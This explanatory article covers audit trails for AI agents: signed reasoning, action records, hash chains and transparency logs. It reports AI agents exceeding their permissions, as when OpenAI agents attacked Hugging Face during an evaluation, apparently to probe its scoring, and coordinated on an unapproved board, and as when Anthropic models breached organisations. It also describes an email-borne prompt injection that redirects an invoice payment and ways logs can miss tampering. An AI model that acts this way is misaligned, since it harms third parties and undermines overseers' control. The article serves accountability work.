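Anthropic and Google already attach signatures to the intermediate steps that their reasoning models write before answering or calling a tool. With many APIs, the customer's harness sends these steps back with the next request so that the model can continue from them. A buggy harness, or an attacker who controls the harness, could insert a step claiming that the user had approved the account ending in 9127.

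Anthropic therefore adds a signature to Claude's reasoning and checks it when the text returns. Google attaches encrypted "thought signatures" to Gemini's output for a similar purpose. Bricken and colleagues warn that sending one model's reasoning to another after a fallback will make the next call fail, so developers have to remove it first. These checks protect only the slot reserved for reasoning, so an email can still imitate the model's reasoning in ordinary text, as GPT-Red's attack did.

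Outsiders also can't verify these signatures, because neither provider publishes a key for checking them. A provider that only needs to recognise its own text can use a keyed hash, in which the same secret key creates and checks the value. A bank or court given that key could check old signatures but also forge new ones. In a dispute over the €450, the company could produce the signed reasoning from its logs, but it would have to ask the provider whether the signature was valid, and the provider might be a party to the dispute.

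An ordinary public-key digital signature would solve this if it covered the request, the answer and the exact version of the model. The bank could then check for itself what the provider claimed to have run. The claim might still be false, but the provider could no longer deny having made it if an audit later found a different model.

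## Signed records of agents' actions, and the incidents of 2026

A public-key signature would commit the provider to a claim about which model answered, but it wouldn't show what the harness did with the answer. When the supplier complains that no money has arrived, the company needs a record of the payment itself. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe that ordinary logs typically record only an event such as "payment executed", without clearly linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it or which agents passed the task along.

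In one of their examples, a user asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. If each company logs only its own part, she can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

### What a record of one payment needs

For the invoice, a useful record would contain something like this:

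| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "Pay the supplier's €450 invoice", from the user at 10:02 |
| Authority | The user's grant of payments up to €1,000, valid until 18:00 |
| Versions | The dated model snapshot, and hashes of the system prompt, the harness and the payment tool's definition |
| Inputs relied on | Amount: the user's request. Account: the body of an email, with the email's hash |
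| Action | Pay €450 to the account ending in 9127 |
| Result | The bank's reply, with its hash |
| Status | Completed |

The harness can fill in most of these rows automatically, but the inputs row is difficult. The harness can identify the source of the account number only if it tracks values outside the model, as CaMeL and FIDES do. Otherwise, it can only list everything the model had read by then, which might be 40 emails.

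Kühlewind and Birkholz give a sample action record for a calendar entry. It lists the agent, the user, the operation, the chain of delegation, and the permission with its expiry time. It has no fields for the software versions, the inputs or the result. In their architecture, separate attestations cover the software versions, and the service that carried out the action keeps a record of the result.

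The status row needs a strict rule. Suppose the assistant sends the payment order and the connection drops before the bank replies. If the assistant logs the payment as "completed", the company may wrongly believe the supplier has its money. If it logs the payment as "failed", it may try again and pay twice. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) describes a rule for this case in the Agent Action Capsule, a draft format for records of agents' actions. A record may call an effect "confirmed" only if it includes a hash of the response the agent received, so without the bank's reply the assistant can record only an attempt.

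The capsule format also requires a record of every action that a policy blocked, that somebody denied, or that timed out. Suppose a policy blocks 19 attempts to pay the account ending in 9127, and the twentieth succeeds through a tool that has no policy. If the log held only successes, a reader would see one odd payment and miss that the agent had kept trying.

Rampalli's own draft adds two references to the capsule, one to proof that somebody authorised the action and one to the state of the agent's memory at the time. The record could then show what the assistant did, whether it was allowed to, and why it relied on the account number. In the invoice fraud, the action and its authorisation look fine, because the bank confirmed the payment and the user had permitted a payment. The fault appears only in the memory state, if the account number came from an untrusted email that the assistant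 had saved.

Both drafts are individual proposals without formal standing. Rampalli warns that a reference is not a proof. An operator can state in the capsule that no untrusted memory influenced the decision, but a checker has to test this against the memory itself before treating it as evidence. The proof of authorisation also relies on a symmetric key, so anyone who can check it can also forge it, as with the keyed signatures on models' reasoning. It would therefore be weak evidence in a dispute between the company and its bank.

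### Three entries in a hash chain

To make later edits visible, the company can link each entry to the previous one with a hash, as ContextNest does with versions of a document. With a toy hash in place of SHA-256, turn each entry into a number and let

*h*ₙ = the remainder when 3 × *h*ₙ₋₁ + entryₙ is divided by 97.

The first entry is the user's request for €450. The second is the payment order, represented by the amount plus the last digits of the account (450 + 9127 = 9577). The third is the bank's confirmation, number 8160. Starting from zero, the chain looks like this:

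```
Entry 1  user's request             450               remainder 62
Entry 2  payment order    3 × 62 + 9577 = 9763        remainder 63
Entry 3  confirmation     3 × 63 + 8160 = 8349        remainder  7
```

The operator, here the company that runs the assistant, signs each hash. Suppose an employee without the signing key changes 9127 to 4403 in the second entry to make the payment look correct. The second hash becomes 92 and the third becomes 94, and neither matches its signature. Deleting the second entry would also be detectable, because the confirmation would then hash to 4 instead of 7.

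Cutting off the end of the chain works better. If the employee removes the third entry, the other two still form a valid chain that ends in 63, and it looks as though the bank never replied. The operator can do more, because it has the key and can rewrite any entry, recompute the hashes and sign them again. An outsider who has kept the last hash, 7, can detect both kinds of tampering:

| What happens | Signed chain alone | With an outsider who kept the last hash |
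|---|---|---|
| An employee changes the account in entry 2 | Detected | Detected |
| An employee deletes entry 2 | Detected | Detected |
| An employee cuts off entry 3 | Missed | Detected |
| The operator rewrites entry 2 and signs everything again | Missed | Detected |
| The assistant makes a second payment and never logs it | Missed | Missed |
| The operator writes 4403 in entry 2 from the start | Missed | Missed |

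The last two rows involve no tampering with the chain. The chain protects entries only after somebody has written them, so it can't reveal a missing entry or correct a false one.

### Receipts and witnesses

A transparency log can serve as the outsider. The IETF's SCITT working group has drafted an architecture for such logs, intended for digital supply chains. The company signs a statement containing the record or its hash and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can then check that the record was in the log, with the same content, at the time of registration.

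If the company registers its records once an hour, it has up to an hour after the payment to change the account number before anyone outside has a copy of the hash. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the company's systems, or as soon as the network permits. If a transparency service might be compromised, they recommend registering each record with several services and checking that the logs agree.

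The Agent Action Capsule ranks records as standalone, chained or anchored, and gives the top rank only to records with a verified SCITT receipt. The ranking helps buyers, since a vendor could otherwise describe all three kinds as "tamper-proof". A false record can still earn the top rank, as Rampalli warns under the heading "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty".

Companies have begun to sell outside checks of this kind. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a gateway, software that an agent's calls to models and tools pass through. The gateway logs approvals and refusals and adds hashes of its logs to a transparency log, while the text stays in the customer's storage. Separately administered witnesses let people outside the platform team detect whether the history has been rewritten or shortened, even if the operator controls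 the log and its signing key.

These are the vendor's claims, and they apply only to history that a witness has already seen. The gateway also can't log a payment that the assistant makes by another route. A witness in another department might satisfy the company's own auditor, but the supplier would have good reason to want one the company doesn't employ.

### Records from the bank's side

To detect an unlogged payment or a false entry, an auditor needs evidence that the company didn't write. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, every party records its own part. The user's software records her request and any approval. The assistant records what it did and which tasks it passed to other agents. The bank records the payment order as it arrived, regardless of what the assistant reported. Other records track how permissions changed, so an auditor can work out what the assistant was allowed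 to do at 10:02 even if the user withdrew the permission at 10:05.

If the operator writes 4403 in its log, the bank's record will still show 9127. If the assistant makes a second payment and doesn't log it, the bank will have a record that the company doesn't. All the records of one task carry a shared identifier, sent with each request, so that an auditor can match them. If the assistant leaves out the identifier, the auditor has to match payments by time and amount, which is easy for one invoice but much harder for 10,000.

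The bank could also refuse any order that arrives without a transparency receipt. This would block unlogged payments and let the bank compare the account in the order with the account in the log before paying. However, an outage at the transparency service would also stop legitimate payments. The requirement also wouldn't expose the fraudster's email if the operator truthfully logged the order but left out where the account number came from.

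Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, objected to an early plan for these records because some services in a chain don't use OAuth. These services accept cookies, API keys or tokens of their own design instead, so the standard needs rules for linking delegations across them. The survey of shared API keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite suggests that this is common.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the parties. Banks are among the services better suited to the design, because payment regulations already require transactions to be attributable and auditable. A small website that an agent visits while comparing prices isn't under that requirement.

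### The AUDIT proposal

Separate companies can match their records only if they use the same formats. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on forming a working group to define those formats. The request proposed a new data model for the records and extensions to HTTP, and possibly OAuth, to carry the shared identifier. It listed six existing areas of IETF work that overlap technically with the proposal, including OAuth, SCITT and Web Bot Auth.

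The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026, and no reason appears in the published history. The overlap may have been a reason, because the existing groups could each have extended their own standards, but this is a guess.

AUDIT got a "Birds of a Feather" session, where participants discuss whether a topic deserves a working group, at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. According to the IETF agenda, the organisers ruled out presentations of particular solutions, set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter, and planned to end with questions to the attendees. Flanagan mentions the session among the meeting's discussions of agent identity. The IETF does not appear to have published the attendees' answers or a decision on forming the group by early December, so AUDIT is still only a proposal.

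### Attribution in the incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give some evidence of how long attribution takes without such standards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists three, all of which happened while companies were testing their systems before release.

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July, during an evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. It published a detailed account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August.

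On the same day as OpenAI's report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Separating those 700 from the rest requires records of individual agents, because an identifier shared by every OpenAI agent would not distinguish between them.

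We can only infer whether signed identities or shared logs would have shortened that week. Signed identities would probably have made little difference. Even under a scheme such as Web Bot Auth, an agent that acts outside its limits may send requests that its operator's software never signs, and an unsigned request doesn't reveal who sent it. Schemes designed for finished products also might not cover agents under test.

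Shared logs would probably have helped more, mainly with the last four days. Hugging Face presumably had the times and origins of the hostile requests, and OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing. If Hugging Face had been able to send its data to every major AI company and have each one search its records within hours, OpenAI might have found the match by 16 or 17 July. A canary like the one proposed in *Who Owns This Agent?* could have done the same if OpenAI had searched for it.

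Neither measure would have worked as fast as someone reading OpenAI's logs during the evaluation. The agents wrote to each other during the attack, so the delay probably came less from missing evidence than from nobody reading the messages in time. Better audit standards alone wouldn't have changed this, because Kühlewind and Birkholz design their records to establish afterwards what happened and leave intervention during a run out of scope.

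Anthropic's case supports the same conclusion. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure came at least three months after the first of these evaluations, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and presumably had records all along. With a signed identity, the three organisations would have known whom to contact, but Anthropic already knew which models it was testing.

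In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. Biometric Update dates this confirmation but not the access, its discovery or its attribution, so readers can't calculate the delay from its account. It also doesn't identify the records used to attribute the access. A later government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. That finding needs a complete record of what the agent opened, because a file missing from the record would appear unopened. The portal's logs would be better evidence than OpenAI's, because OpenAI has an interest in the outcome.

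Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim guidance in August, after several incidents involving unsanctioned actions by AI systems. The guidance calls for a unique identity for each agent, tamper-proof logs of its activity and the ability to halt it immediately. If the inference about Hugging Face is right, the ability to halt agents would have mattered most in July, provided somebody was watching the logs and knew when to use it.

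### What happened and why

Even with access to the agents' messages and reasoning, METR was tentative about their motive. It said the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. A log can show that an agent sent a message, but someone has to interpret it, and the agent's stated reason may not be what caused its action.

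Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, separate what influenced an agent's action from what evidence supported it, two questions that people tend to merge when they ask why an agent did something. They represent an agent's run as a graph that links its inputs, steps and outputs, with different kinds of link for influence and support. The fraudster's email influenced the payment but didn't support it, because an unsigned line from an unknown sender is no evidence of the supplier's account number. If nobody has judged whether a source supports a claim, they record only a "candidate" link, which shows that content may have passed from one to the other.

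Investigators can test whether the fraudster's line in the email influenced the assistant by rerunning the request with and without it. Suppose the assistant pays the account ending in 9127 in all 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 runs without it. That would be strong evidence that the line caused the payment, but only if the company had recorded the exact model version, prompt and tools. To find out whether the payment was justified, someone has to check the account with the supplier, because rerunning the request can't settle that.

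Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents. They found few reports of traces that would reveal tampering or carry an attestation, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tested the complete path from an agent's inputs to its final output. They built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some systems. They also warn that many of the works on enforcement and monitoring, where they found the sharpest gaps, had not yet been peer reviewed. The scarcity of tamper-evident traces is still surprising, since software engineers have used hash chains and signed logs for decades.

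### Private data in the logs

The details that make a record useful to an investigator also make it sensitive. The invoice record contains the user's words, the supplier's bank details and part of an email. A log of everything an assistant does in a year could include medical appointments, salary negotiations and passwords pasted into a chat.

Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want formats that let a company publish only a hash and keep the text under its own control. A plain hash of a short record gives weak protection, because outsiders can guess the contents. Suppose a competitor knows that a record reads "pay €450 to account X" and that X has ten digits. A computer that calculates a billion hashes per second can try all ten billion possibilities in ten seconds and see which one matches. Rampalli recommends including a secret random value, called a salt, in the hash, which makes guessing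 impractical.

Hashes also don't hide when something happened. A registration at 10:02 shows that the company's assistant did something then, and the shared identifier shows roughly how many steps and parties the task involved. The identifier would also make it easier to link a person's activities across services, which is Flanagan's main worry about agent identity. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using different identifiers for different services, or encrypting them so that only a chosen auditor can read them. Either approach makes it harder for everyone else to match records, including a victim trying to find out whose agent attacked it.

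An append-only log also conflicts with a user's wish to have her data deleted. If the log contains only salted hashes, the company can delete the text and the salt and leave the hash in place. The log still shows that the company recorded something at 10:02, but nobody can recover what it was, not even an auditor looking for the €450 two years later.
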